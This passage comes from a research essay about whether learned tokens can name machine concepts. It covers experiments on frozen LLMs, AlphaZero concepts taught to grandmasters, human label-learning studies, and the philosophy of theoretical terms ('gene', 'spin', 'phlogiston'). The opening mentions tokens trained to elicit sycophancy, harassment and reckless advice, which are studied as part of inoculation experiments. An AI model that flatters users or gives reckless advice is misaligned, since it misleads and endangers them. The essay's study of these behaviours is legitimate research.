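The token's position among the word embeddings did not predict any of this. On OLMo, its embedding stayed close to that of "thing" (cosine similarity 0.75 to 0.80), yet its state became the most isolated of the three. The random vector was further from the vocabulary than any trained vector, but it produced a fairly ordinary state.

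Most of the typed prompts were single tokens, a tiny and simple sample of what a user could type. A longer prompt might therefore come closer to the learned token's state in the fine-tuned models. The small sample makes the result for the frozen models more convincing, because even it included text that went at least as far as the learned token.

Isolation also doesn't guarantee that inoculation will work. The sycophancy token was well separated from typed text, but the models had learned the behaviour without it. The harassment token was separated only on OLMo.

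The frozen model is the relevant case for the claim that people need new words to discuss machine concepts, because a word for an existing concept should refer to something the model already contains. In the frozen model, too, the English label affected behaviour more than the learned token did. Africa and Holmes measured how much each raised the log-odds of a reckless answer over a safe one. The English label raised them by 4 to 14, multiplying the odds by at least 55. The token raised them by 0.6 to 1.6 on Qwen, multiplying the odds by at most about 5, and had no effect on Gemma. On OLMo, its effect was no larger than that of other one-word prompts.

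Africa and Holmes trained the token mainly to name the behaviour, and words trained purely to control answers might have a stronger effect. In Hewitt and colleagues' AxBench test, such words did about as well as English descriptions, but nobody has compared the states they produce with those typed text produces. Reckless advice is also easy to describe in English, so a better test would train a word in a frozen model on examples of a concept that nobody had managed to describe, then search for typed prompts with the same effect. Finding one would show that the word was an abbreviation. If the search failed, such a prompt might still exist, because there is no efficient way to check them all.

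## Can people learn and use words for machine concepts?

Experiments on learned words have so far used models as the learners. Apparently nobody has tested whether people can work out what such a word covers and apply it correctly to new cases. But researchers have taught people strategies that machines discovered, and psychologists have studied whether a name makes a category easier to learn.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

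The closest experiment used chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero, a game-playing program, for concepts that people lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. They started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since these were likely to involve something the program had learned late in training.

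For each position, AlphaZero's search gives a preferred continuation and several inferior ones. Let *z*⁺(*t*) be the network's activity *t* moves into the preferred line, and *z*⁻(*t*) its activity at the same point in an inferior one. The researchers looked for a vector *v* that satisfies

*v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*) at every move *t*,

while keeping its entries as small as possible and most of them at zero. If the activity were only two numbers, (3, 1) in the preferred line and (1, 2) in the inferior one, the vector (1, 0) would work because it gives 3 and 1. The vector then represents something that the preferred line has more of. (A vector of zeros also meets the condition as printed, so the actual calculation presumably requires a minimum difference.)

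Schut and colleagues next tested whether another program could learn the concept each vector represented. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the finished program's move in positions exemplifying the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. They removed the 97.6% of concepts that failed this test. For those that passed, 50 rounds of training on a small set of positions improved the earlier version as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play.

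The researchers then checked for novelty. They tried to reconstruct each vector from patterns in the network's activity on grandmasters' games, and again from patterns in its activity on AlphaZero's own games:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games.

They kept a concept only if this score was positive for every number of patterns they used, which removed another 27.1%. A positive score means the concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but it doesn't prove that no grandmaster had thought of the idea.

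Each grandmaster attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
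| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper reports a gain of 6% for the fourth player, which doesn't follow from the scores. Overall, the players solved 25% of the puzzles before teaching and 47% after. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did the same on three and got worse on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. If they calculated the error across the 13 concepts, it should be at least about 0.32, because the gains are whole numbers that add up to 11, with eight positive and two negative. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, instead of seven. This is still decent evidence of improvement, but it comes from four people.

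It is harder to say what the players learned. Schut and colleagues describe no comparison group that solved both sets of puzzles without teaching, so the players may simply have learned to expect strange, quiet moves in any puzzle from AlphaZero. The researchers raise this possibility, but reply that players at this level look for such moves anyway. Teaching some players with random positions from AlphaZero's games would have addressed it better. The researchers made this comparison with the student program, which learned a concept faster from examples of it than from random positions. But training on one concept also made the program better at random positions, so part of what it learned was more general than the concept.

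Schut and colleagues never named the concepts or showed the grandmasters any labels. They think describing a new concept in existing words will make it resemble old ones. They describe one concept only roughly, as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board".

Two puzzles for another concept show the difficulty. In the first, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to a different square, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still be better. In the second, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move and later sacrificed a pawn near its own king. The grandmaster missed both ideas and solved none of the puzzles for this concept before the lesson, but solved two of four new ones afterward.

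Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. A name alone would not have been enough to determine which other positions belong to the concept.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Go provides evidence from many more players, under less controlled conditions. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study by Choi and colleagues, which found that the quality of Go players' decisions was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program of AlphaGo's type appeared. By the researchers' measure, quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off in less than two years at a gain of two points. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

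Other things could have changed in 2017, so Shin and colleagues used a natural experiment. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the program and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. In a further study, they found that players were also making more novel moves, and that this was associated with better decisions. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports a marked increase in new opening ideas in data for 2018 to 2021.

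At the same time, human moves came to resemble the machines' moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* compares the moves in human games from the past 300 years with those chosen by a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor. The moves matched more and more often over time, with a steep rise after 2017.

Players clearly learned from the programs, but they may not have learned the programs' concepts. Someone can memorise an opening and win more games without being able to apply the idea behind it to new positions.

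### Passing a machine's strategy from person to person

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, tested this kind of transfer with 1,155 people. The participants played a game on networks of 12 points, moving ten times along links worth between −50 and 400 points. A player who always took the best immediate reward could earn at most ten times 200, or 2,000 points. The best strategy was to accept three losses first, because they led to the links worth 400:

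3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650.

The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were programs that had found the best strategy after about five minutes of training. From the second generation on, each participant saw the average scores of five earlier players, chose one to learn from, and copied that player's moves on four networks. Participants then solved new networks, and the next generation could learn from their solutions. No participant got the same network twice, so memorising a route did not help.

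In the populations without programs, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy. In nine of the 15 populations that began with programs, people were still using it in the last generation, long after the programs had gone. About 87% of participants chose to learn from the player with the highest score, which helped the strategy survive.

Brinkmann and colleagues also asked participants to write down how they played. In populations that began with programs, 30% to 50% of each later generation mentioned accepting losses on purpose, while almost nobody did in most of the other populations. Participants never saw each other's descriptions, so they learned the strategy from examples and put it into words themselves.

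This experiment gives stronger evidence than the chess study that people can pick up a machine's general idea, because it had a comparison group and far more participants. But the idea is easy to express in ordinary English. People rarely found it on their own because they avoided losses, and once they had seen it work, they didn't need a new word for it. Brinkmann and colleagues had also adjusted the task to suit human learners. In pilot experiments, people could not learn or pass on strategies that required long, precise sequences of moves. The chess concepts had also passed a strict test of teachability. So neither experiment shows what share of a machine's concepts people could learn.

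### What does a name add to examples?

In both experiments people learned without names. A name might have made learning easier, and the best-known evidence for this comes from Lupyan, Rakison and McClelland (2007). They asked students to imagine exploring a planet with two kinds of alien, one to approach and one to avoid, which differed slightly in the shape of their heads and bases. After each choice, a sound indicated whether the choice was correct. Some students then also saw the alien's name, "leebish" or "grecious". The name gave them no information beyond what they had from the sound, yet students who saw names learned faster.

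In a second experiment with 75 people, the researchers compared written names, spoken names, no names, and a wordless cue in which the alien moved up or down to show where it lived. The names helped more than the movement did, which suggested that words have a special effect on learning.

Kaicher (2025), in *Replication of 'Language is not Just for Talking'*, repeated this second experiment online with 76 people, who each completed nine blocks of 16 trials. People given names did not learn faster than people without them, and their overall accuracy was not reliably higher (*p* = 0.30). Those who heard the names scored about 8.5 percentage points higher than those who read them, but the analysis treated the nine scores from each person as independent, which makes this difference look more certain than it is.

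The replication does not rule out a benefit. It had 38 people in the two groups with names and 38 in the other two, so it could easily have missed a moderate one. Its participants were also 44 years old on average, much older than the students in the original study. However, it used the same aliens and names. It is the only replication listed under *Language is not Just for Talking* in FORRT's online register of replications, where its source is given as *Are Redundant Labels Helpful during Category Learning* (Kaicher, Markman and Gwilliams, 2026).

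A name may make some categories easier to learn and others harder. *Linguistic Overhypotheses in Category Learning* presents a computer model in which a name leads learners to expect a certain kind of category, so they learn that kind faster and other kinds more slowly. Names could therefore make machine concepts harder to learn, since these may not be organised the way people expect named categories to be.

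A name can also make different people's categories more alike. In *Mind Melds*, Suffill, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024) showed students two families of unfamiliar shapes that were easy to tell apart. One group heard the nonsense words "talp" and "gek" with the shapes, and another heard noise. Both groups matched shapes with 98% accuracy. The students then arranged 20 shapes on a screen, putting similar ones close together. The researchers compared each pair of students by correlating the distances between all pairs of shapes in their two arrangements.

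The students who had heard the words separated the two families more sharply, and their arrangements were more similar to one another. A second experiment replicated the basic result. In earlier work with pictures of mountains, Suffill and colleagues had found that names increased agreement only when people were trying to coordinate their categories.

For a new word, agreement between speakers may matter more than learning speed. Two researchers who study the same examples of a machine concept could form slightly different ideas of it, and a shared name might bring those ideas closer together. But they could agree and still both be wrong about the model. The experimenters designed the shapes to fall into obvious families, whereas the boundary of a machine concept may be far from obvious.

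### What makes a new word spread?

A word that helps a few people learn a concept can still disappear. Altmann, Pierrehumbert and Motter (2011), in *Niche as a Determinant of Word Fate in Online Groups*, studied which words gained and lost ground in internet discussion groups. For each word, they calculated

range of users = number of people who used it / number expected from its frequency.

If a word occurs 100 times and chance would spread those uses over 80 people, but only eight people use it, the ratio of actual to expected users is 0.1. A similar ratio measures the word's spread across topics. Words with a wide range of users and topics tended to do better later, and over short periods range mattered much more than how common a word already was.

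By this measure, a word for a machine concept would start at a disadvantage, because only a few researchers would use it at first, mostly to talk about one model. The word would have a better chance if the concept also turned up in other models, or if people outside research found it useful for describing what chatbots do.

Words can spread from models to people. Yakura and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, transcribed about 280,000 videos of academic talks and speeches. After ChatGPT's release, speakers used more words typical of its writing, such as "delve". Some of them may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT had edited, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean their own vocabulary had changed.

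But "delve" was an English word long before language models existed, and its spread did not give anyone a new concept. In the network game, a strategy spread from player to player without any word for it. Counting how often people use a learned word would therefore be weak evidence of whether they had learned the concept. Researchers would need to check whether people apply the word to the same new cases as each other, and whether the model applies it to those cases too.

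### Testing a learned word on people

Researchers could run such a test with existing methods. They would train a word in a frozen model for a concept without an obvious English name, and check that the model can both recognise and produce examples of the concept. They would then collect pairs of answers to the same questions, one written with the word in the request and one without, and set some pairs aside for the final test. Different groups of people would study different material.

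| Group | Material |
|---|---|
| Name | Pairs of answers, with the new word attached to the one that has the concept |
| No name | The same pairs, with the same answer highlighted |
| Description | The same pairs, plus the model's description of the word in ordinary English |
| Unrelated pairs | Pairs from the same model that differ in other ways |

Afterwards, everyone would see the pairs set aside earlier and choose the answer that has the concept. Guessing would be right half the time. If the first group did better than the second, the name itself would have helped. The last group would show how much people gain just from getting used to the model's style, a control the chess study lacked. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, the researchers would need about 64 people in each, whereas Kaicher had 19.

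People would also have to use the word with each other. To test this, two people who had learned it from different examples could take turns using it to describe an answer, which the other would try to pick out from several. The researchers could check a few weeks later whether anyone still used the word unprompted.

A human version of plug-in evaluation would show whether the word was necessary. Successful learners would write down what they thought the word meant, and newcomers would sort the answers using only that definition. If the newcomers did just as well, the word would only be an abbreviation of the definition. If they did much worse, the learners would have learned something they couldn't easily put into words, as the grandmasters may have done.

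The result would depend heavily on the concept. A word for flattery would be easy to learn, but only because people already have the concept. A concept that a model represents in thousands of numbers might be impossible for anyone to learn. The researchers would therefore have to choose a range of concepts before seeing which ones people can learn, teach words for all of them, and report the failures along with the successes.

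## How did "gene" and "spin" gain meaning before anyone knew what they named?

Someone who learned a word for a machine concept from examples might apply it correctly without being able to define it. Scientists have often been in this position. Geneticists used "gene" for decades before they knew what genes were made of, and physicists still use "spin" for a property that most of them think involves no spinning. Both words are theoretical terms. They name things that nobody can observe directly, and scientists introduce them by describing the role those things play in a theory.

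### "A very applicable little word"

The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen coined "gene" in a 1909 textbook. Biologists already had several words for units of heredity, but most of them implied a theory about what the units were. Hugo de Vries, for example, used "pangene" for particles that he believed carried hereditary characters inside cells. Johannsen shortened the word to "gene" and used it without assuming that such particles existed.

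Johannsen's own evidence came from lines of beans he bred between 1900 and 1903, each descended from a single self-fertilised plant. The beans within a line varied in weight, but the line's average stayed the same in the next generation whether he planted only the heaviest or only the lightest. These averages differed between lines. He concluded that plants inherit something that can't be determined from the appearance of any one bean. He called this inherited constitution the genotype and the visible result the phenotype.

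In a 1911 paper, Johannsen described "gene" as "a very applicable little word" for the unit factors that breeding experiments had revealed. He saw no value yet in a hypothesis about what genes were, but he was sure that the word covered something real. He also dismissed as pure speculation the idea that particles in the chromosomes carry separate parts of the inheritance. According to Roll-Hansen's *The holist tradition in twentieth century genetics* (2014), Johannsen's terms originally meant something different from what they meant in the Modern Synthesis, the mid-century union of genetics with Darwin's theory of evolution.

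Biologists also coined other words around the same time as "gene". *Genotype does not determine phenotype* (Sapp, 2014) credits William Bateson with "genetics", "zygote" and "allelomorph", which biologists later shortened to "allele". Geneticists could therefore explain each new word partly through the others.

### Mapping genes before finding them

The speculation that Johannsen had dismissed soon proved useful. *Thomas Hunt Morgan and his legacy* (Lewis, 1998) describes 17 years of work at Columbia University that began in 1910, when Morgan found a fruit fly with white eyes instead of red. Morgan and his students concluded that genes lie in a line along the chromosomes.

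Their main evidence was recombination. When a fly produces eggs, the two chromosomes of a pair can exchange segments, which separates genes the fly inherited together. Genes that are further apart should separate more often, so in 1913 Morgan's student Alfred Sturtevant used the frequency of separation as a measure of distance. The genes for white eyes and vermilion eyes separated in about 30% of cases, and those for vermilion eyes and miniature wings in about 3%. If the vermilion gene lies between the other two, the genes for white eyes and miniature wings should separate in about 33% of cases. Sturtevant's figure was about 34%. He could therefore order genes and estimate their spacing without knowing what any of them was.

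As late as 1934, Morgan said in his Nobel lecture, *The Relation of Genetics to Physiology and Medicine*, that geneticists did not agree on whether genes were real or purely fictitious, and that the answer made no difference at the level of their experiments.

Genes turned out to be made of DNA. In 1944 Oswald Avery and his colleagues showed that DNA from one strain of bacteria could permanently alter another strain, and in 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick worked out its structure. This didn't settle what "gene" meant. Geneticists had assumed that the unit that affects a trait was also the smallest unit that could mutate or recombine, but in the 1950s Seymour Benzer found that a single gene in a virus contained many sites where mutation or recombination could happen. In 1977 biologists discovered that many genes are split into pieces, which cells can join in different ways to make different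 proteins. Other genes produce only RNA. By 2007 one group of genome researchers was defining a gene as a union of DNA sequences that together encode a coherent set of potentially overlapping products. Biologists still don't all agree on a definition.

### A property without a picture

Unlike "gene", the word "spin" suggested a definite physical picture, which physicists later mostly gave up. They had described the property under a much more cautious name before it was called "spin".

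Atoms give off light at particular wavelengths, called spectral lines. In metals such as sodium, many of these lines come in close pairs. In the early 1920s physicists attributed the pairs to the atom's core, meaning everything except the outermost electron. To fit the measurements, they had to assume that the core was twice as magnetic as orbiting charges with the same amount of rotation should be.

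Wolfgang Pauli tested this explanation in December 1924. Giulini (2007), in *Electron Spin or "Classically Non-Describable Two-Valuedness"*, sets out the argument. The inner electrons of a heavy atom move at a considerable fraction of the speed of light, so relativity should change the ratio of their magnetism to their angular momentum. For the innermost electrons, the correction factor is

√(1 − (*Z*/137)²),

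where *Z* is the charge of the nucleus. For an atom with *Z* = 80, the factor is √(1 − 0.34) = 0.81, a reduction of 19%. Measurements on heavy elements were accurate to about 1% and showed nothing of the kind. Pauli concluded that the core was not responsible. He attributed the pairs to a "classically indescribable two-valuedness" of the outer electron and deliberately offered no picture of it.

Wolfgang Pauli assigned four quantum numbers to each electron, one more than anyone could explain by its motion through space. George Uhlenbeck and Samuel Goudsmit, two students in Leiden, studied this work in the summer of 1925. Uhlenbeck (1976), in *Fifty Years of Spin*, recalls that the argument seemed to him like "abracadabra". He had learned that each quantum number corresponds to a degree of freedom, an independent way to move. A point electron has only three, so he supposed that the electron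 must also rotate. Goudsmit (1971), in *The discovery of the electron spin*, remembers replying, "What is a degree of freedom?" But Goudsmit knew the spectra very well, and saw at once that a rotating magnetic electron would fit them.

In a letter to a German journal dated 17 October 1925, Uhlenbeck and Goudsmit proposed that every electron rotates with an angular momentum of *ħ*/2, where *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π. They also gave it a magnetic moment of *eħ*/2*mc*, where *e* is the electron's charge, *m* its mass and *c* the speed of light. This is twice the value expected from its angular momentum.

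### Faster than light

Uhlenbeck then consulted Hendrik Lorentz, the senior figure in Dutch physics, who calculated how fast such an electron would have to turn. A simple version of the calculation treats the electron as a hollow sphere. Sebens (2018), in *How Electrons Spin*, gives its angular momentum as

*L* = (2/3)*mvR*,

where *R* is the radius and *v* the speed at the equator. If *L* is *ħ*/2, then *v* = 3*ħ*/(4*mR*). A common estimate of the radius at the time was *e*²/*mc*², about 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ cm. Substituting this for *R* gives

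*v* = (3/4) × (*ħc*/*e*²) × *c* = 0.75 × 137 × *c* ≈ 103*c*.

The electron's surface would therefore have to move at about 100 times the speed of light, which relativity forbids. Uhlenbeck remembered Lorentz's result as ten times the speed of light. He may have combined two results, because Lorentz also found that the electron's magnetic energy would require a radius at least ten times larger. With that radius, the formula gives a surface speed of about ten times the speed of light.

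Uhlenbeck wanted to withdraw the letter, but his supervisor, Paul Ehrenfest, had already sent it and told him, "You are both young enough to be able to afford a stupidity!" Ralph Kronig had thought of electron spin months earlier and shown the idea to Pauli. According to Leiden University's *Discovery of electron spin*, Pauli ridiculed it as clever but unconnected with reality, and Kronig never published it.

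The second difficulty was a factor of two. An electron's spin can point in two directions relative to its orbit, and the difference in energy between them should explain the paired lines, but Werner Heisenberg calculated this difference and got twice the measured value. A few months later, Llewellyn Thomas showed that Heisenberg had overlooked an effect of relativity. The calculation treats the electron as if it were at rest, but the frame of reference attached to the electron slowly turns as it orbits. Let *g* be the ratio of magnetism to angular momentum, on a scale where an ordinary orbiting charge has the value 1. The energy difference is proportional to *g* without Thomas's correction and to *g* − 1 with it. For an electron *g* is 2, so the correction halves the result.

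This convinced even Pauli that electrons have an intrinsic angular momentum, though he never accepted that they were rotating balls. In 1927 he built spin into quantum mechanics by giving the electron a wave function with two components. In 1928 Paul Dirac published a relativistic equation for the electron, and both factors of two follow from it without assuming a rotating body. Giulini adds that *g* = 2 can be obtained just as naturally from Pauli's equation, so Dirac usually gets a little too much credit.

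Physicists agree on how much spin an electron has but still disagree about whether it rotates, even though most textbooks now warn students not to take the word literally. Giulini argues that nobody has proved that every classical model of a rotating electron conflicts with relativity, because the simple calculations leave out stresses in the electron's surface and the exact problem is unsolved. Sebens claims that electrons do rotate. He treats the electron as a field spread over a region large enough for its mass and charge to circulate below the speed of light, and attributes the doubled magnetism to charge circulating twice as fast as mass.

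### A term that failed

"Phlogiston" had many of the same advantages. Georg Ernst Stahl and other chemists of the early 18th century used the word for a substance they thought things release when they burn. The theory connected processes that look very different. According to the theory, wood loses phlogiston to the air when it burns, and a metal loses it when strong heat turns the metal to powder. Heating the powder with charcoal, which is rich in phlogiston, restores the metal. A candle goes out in a closed jar because the air can't absorb any more phlogiston.

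One problem was that metals gain weight when they turn to powder, although they were supposed to be losing phlogiston. In the 1770s and 1780s, Antoine Lavoisier explained this by saying that burning things combine with part of the air, which he called oxygen. Joseph Priestley had produced the same gas in 1774 and named it "dephlogisticated air", because things burned so well in it that he thought it must have lost its phlogiston. Within a generation most chemists had stopped using the word "phlogiston".

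Chemists used "phlogiston" consistently, taught it to students and built successful experiments around it, but none of this guaranteed that the word named anything. An account of how theoretical terms get their meaning therefore has to explain why "gene" named something despite how much its users didn't know, and why "phlogiston" didn't.

### Naming whatever fills a role

One account begins with Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher who showed in the 1920s how to state a theory without its new terms. Rudolf Carnap developed the method, and David Lewis turned it into an account of meaning in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970). A small theory about the flowers of pea plants shows how it works:

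- Every plant has two genes for flower colour, one from each parent.
- A parent passes on either of its two genes with a probability of 1/2.
- Each gene is of the dominant or the recessive form. A plant has white flowers if both its genes are recessive, and purple flowers otherwise.

"Gene", "dominant" and "recessive" are new here, while "plant", "parent" and the colours are familiar. To write the Ramsey sentence, one replaces each new term with a variable and states that something fits:

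∃*X* ∃*Y* ∃*Z* (every plant has two *X*s, one from each parent; a parent passes on each of its *X*s with probability 1/2; every *X* is *Y* or *Z*; a plant has white flowers if both its *X*s are *Z*, and purple flowers otherwise).

The symbol ∃ means "there is". The sentence contains no genetic vocabulary but makes the same predictions about flowers as the original theory. If both parents have one *Y* and one *Z*, a quarter of their offspring should have white flowers, because 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Gregor Mendel counted 224 white-flowered plants out of 929, or 24%.

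On Lewis's account, "gene" names whatever does the job of *X*, provided that exactly one kind of thing does it. If nothing does, the word names nothing, although Lewis allows it to name something that comes close enough. This fits well with Johannsen's attitude, since he knew what genes did in breeding experiments and left it to others to find out what genes were.

The small theory is too weak to pick out genes, though, because a pea plant's chromosomes would satisfy its Ramsey sentence just as well. Chromosomes also come in pairs, one from each parent, and a parent passes on either member of a pair with a probability of 1/2. Recombination ruled them out, because two genes on the same chromosome can separate, so each must be smaller than the chromosome. Each such discovery added a condition to the role and left fewer candidates. Benzer's results then showed that nothing met all the conditions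 geneticists had imposed, because the smallest unit of mutation was not the unit that affects a trait. Geneticists kept the word "gene" because segments of DNA came close enough to meeting those conditions.

The question of how closely something must fit a word's role matters even more for "spin". If rotation is part of the role, and most physicists are right that nothing rotates, then nothing fits perfectly. It seems more sensible to say that the angular momentum, the magnetism and the two possible directions mattered most, and that rotation was an optional picture. But even the role of phlogiston is filled to some extent by electrons, which metals give up when they combine with oxygen. Lewis's account therefore needs a way to count "spin" as a success and "phlogiston" as a failure, and the Ramsey sentence alone doesn't provide one.

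### Naming whatever causes these samples

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam proposed a different account in the 1970s. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, divide Kripke's version into three parts. First, somebody attaches a word to a thing, as parents do when they name a baby. The word then passes from speaker to speaker, each intending to use it for the same thing as the last. Finally, any speaker in this chain can use the word to refer to the thing, even if most of what they believe about it is false.

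Putnam applied the idea to substances. People attached "water" to samples from rivers and wells, and the word names whatever has the same underlying nature as most of those samples. Nobody had to know that water is H₂O for the word to refer to it. Putnam also pointed out that most speakers rely on experts. Someone who can't tell gold from brass can still talk about gold, because other people can test it.

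In genetics, the samples would be pairs of organisms with an inherited difference, such as white-eyed and red-eyed flies, and "gene" would name whatever causes the difference. This explains how Johannsen and Morgan could disagree about chromosomes and still mean the same thing by the word. For "spin", the samples would be the paired spectral lines, which had the same cause whether or not anyone imagined a rotating ball.

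This account makes it too easy for a word to refer to something, as "phlogiston" shows. If the word names whatever was responsible for burning in the chemists' samples, it might well name oxygen. Stahl would then have been right that phlogiston exists and wrong only in thinking that burning things release it rather than absorb it. Most people would say instead that phlogiston doesn't exist.

Each sample also belongs to many kinds. A white-eyed fly is a fly, an insect and an animal. The inherited cause of its white eyes could be an altered stretch of DNA, the chromosome that contains it, or the protein the cell makes from it. Pointing at the fly doesn't determine which of these the new word names. Whoever introduces the word has to add at least a rough description, such as "the inherited unit that makes the difference", and the account then starts to resemble Lewis's.

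Philip Kitcher combined the two in 1978. He argued that different uses of one term can have different origins, some in an encounter with a thing and others in a description. When Priestley reported how pleasant it was to breathe dephlogisticated air, he was referring to the gas he had just inhaled, which was oxygen. When he explained it as what remains after phlogiston has left the air, he was referring to nothing. Kitcher chooses the reading that makes the best sense of what the speaker said, given what the speaker believed.

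This explains how Lavoisier could learn from experiments that Priestley described in the words of a false theory. It also fits "gene", since one biologist may identify a gene by its place on a map and another by the protein it helps to make. Usually both pick out the same stretch of DNA, so biologists can use the word without sharing a single definition. The drawback is that a word may have a settled reference only in particular uses.

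### Training as a kind of naming

Cappelen and Dever adapt Kripke's account to AI. They imagine SmartCredit, a program that a bank uses to decide who is a high-risk borrower, and ask why its output means "high risk". Kripke's account doesn't apply as it stands, because SmartCredit never points at anything and has no intention of using a word as others use it. Cappelen and Dever therefore look for something more abstract that could do the same job. They propose that training attaches the output to the property of being high risk, since programmers label thousands of past borrowers as high or low risk and training rewards the program for matching the labels.

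The training examples for a learned word show a concept without defining it, much as samples of water fixed the meaning of "water" before anyone knew its chemistry.

The difficulties also carry over to AI programs. Suppose a programmer wrongly labels three safe borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk. Cappelen and Dever ask whether the program's output means "high risk" or "high risk, or one of A, B and C". One could say it stands for the property all the labelled cases in fact share, or for the property the programmer meant to mark.

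Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for single-sentence answers, but the accepted answers may also have shared the style of the stronger model that wrote them. If the researchers' intention determines the word's meaning, it means "single-sentence" and any change of style is a side effect, but if the examples determine it, the style may be part of the meaning.

People's intentions mostly can't settle what a word for a machine concept means. When Hewitt and colleagues trained a word on the answers that Gemma had scored highest, they had no particular quality in mind beyond "whatever Gemma scores highly". Intentions can settle the meaning of a learned word when people already have the concept, but that is when they least need a new word.

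The scoring method also matters. Cappelen and Dever compare two penalties for a program that gives a high-risk borrower too low a probability of being high risk. When that probability falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the Brier score, which squares the error, rises by less than 2%. Log-loss, which uses the logarithm of the probability, rises from 2 to 3, or by 50%. Log-loss therefore trains a program to avoid extreme mistakes. If the hardest cases are bitcoin speculators, the program's output might be read as "high risk" or as "bitcoin speculator, or high risk for some other reason". The choice of training loss likewise made a large difference to the learned word for flattery.

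Cappelen and Dever choose between such readings by asking which one would give the program's users the most knowledge. If a bank refuses loans to all bitcoin speculators anyway, it gains more from the first reading, because "high risk" is a good reason to turn down the remaining applicants and "high risk or a speculator" is not. The drawback is that one trained network could mean different things in two banks with different policies. Cappelen and Dever accept that meaning depends on circumstances outside the program, but this may not satisfy a researcher who wants to know what a vector stands for inside a model, since no examination of the model would answer that question.

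### Alien concepts and borrowed words

A sceptic could object that this method would find meaning anywhere. In a later paper, *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) imagine someone who claims, based on where a pet rock's quartz crystals are, that the rock is saying it's snowing. They answer that a proposed source of meaning has to explain what meanings are for, such as guiding action or passing on information. The crystals do none of these things. A learned word has a better claim to meaning, because it changes a model's answers in a way that people can predict and use.

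Other philosophers disagree about whether the ordinary words that language models produce refer to anything. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, argues that they can, because models learned the words from people, whose use of each word traces back to the thing it names. Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy replied that this argument works at best for a narrow class of expressions, such as proper names. The debate offers little help with a learned word like "~short", which has no history of human use. If it has a meaning, that meaning must come from its training and from how the model and its users go on to use it.

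The later paper also considers what people could do if a program sorted things into a category they had no word for. They could introduce "gloobish" to mean "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". Cappelen and Dever call this semantic deference and consider it too easy. Someone who knows no Greek could similarly declare that "iliadic" means whatever the first line of the *Iliad* means, and would understand Homer no better. People would instead want metasemantic deference, in which they rely on the program to fix the word's meaning, but the word stands for the category itself and the program is not part of what it means.

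It is unclear how people could achieve this. When people rely on an expert, they normally believe the expert knows more about the subject, but an AI system may not know things in the relevant sense. Cappelen and Dever suggest that people could perhaps learn such a category from examples, but warn that even a complete list of its members might not reveal the principle behind it. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions had only a handful of examples.

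"Gene" began rather like the minimal version of "gloobish". In 1911 it meant little more than "whatever it is that these crosses reveal". It gained meaning as geneticists found out how genes were arranged, what changed them and what they did. A minimal definition can therefore be a reasonable start, if researchers go on to do this work.

### What learned words still lack

The clearest difference is that hardly any theory surrounds a learned word. One can write a Ramsey sentence for "~short" from what the experiments established:

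∃*X* (when *X* is present in a request, Gemma's answers average about 54 words instead of 787).

Many things fit this description, including the instruction to be brief, a limit on output length and perhaps dozens of unrelated vectors. Researchers would need laws that connect a word for a machine concept to other things. They might find, for example, that the word activates a certain feature in the middle layers, that the same feature appears in other models, and that two such words combine predictably. Sturtevant could predict the distance between two genes from their distances to a third. Nobody can yet make a comparable prediction about three learned words, and even two often interfere with each other.

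Learned words also have no community to correct their use. Between October 1925 and the following spring, Lorentz, Heisenberg, Einstein, Bohr and Thomas all worked on the idea of the spinning electron, and Pauli kept attacking it. They could do this because they all had the same spectra to check it against. A learned word usually belongs to one small team and one model, so no expert is in a position to correct a user who applies it wrongly. Researchers can ask the model instead whether a text is an example of the word. But a model that learned the word only from requests often fails such tests, so its answer may conflict with how it responds when someone uses the word in a request.

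A learned word also differs from "gene" because it is a vector that acts on the model, whereas the word "gene" has no effect on a fly. Training selects the vector because it produces the right answers, and it may do so without acting on whatever made the model prefer those answers. If researchers train a word on the answers Gemma rated highly, the vector could make Gemma write effusively while its ratings depend on something else. On the causal account, the researchers could still use the word as a name for the hidden cause of the ratings, as Morgan's students did for the cause of white eyes. They would then have to check whether the vector has anything to do with that cause.

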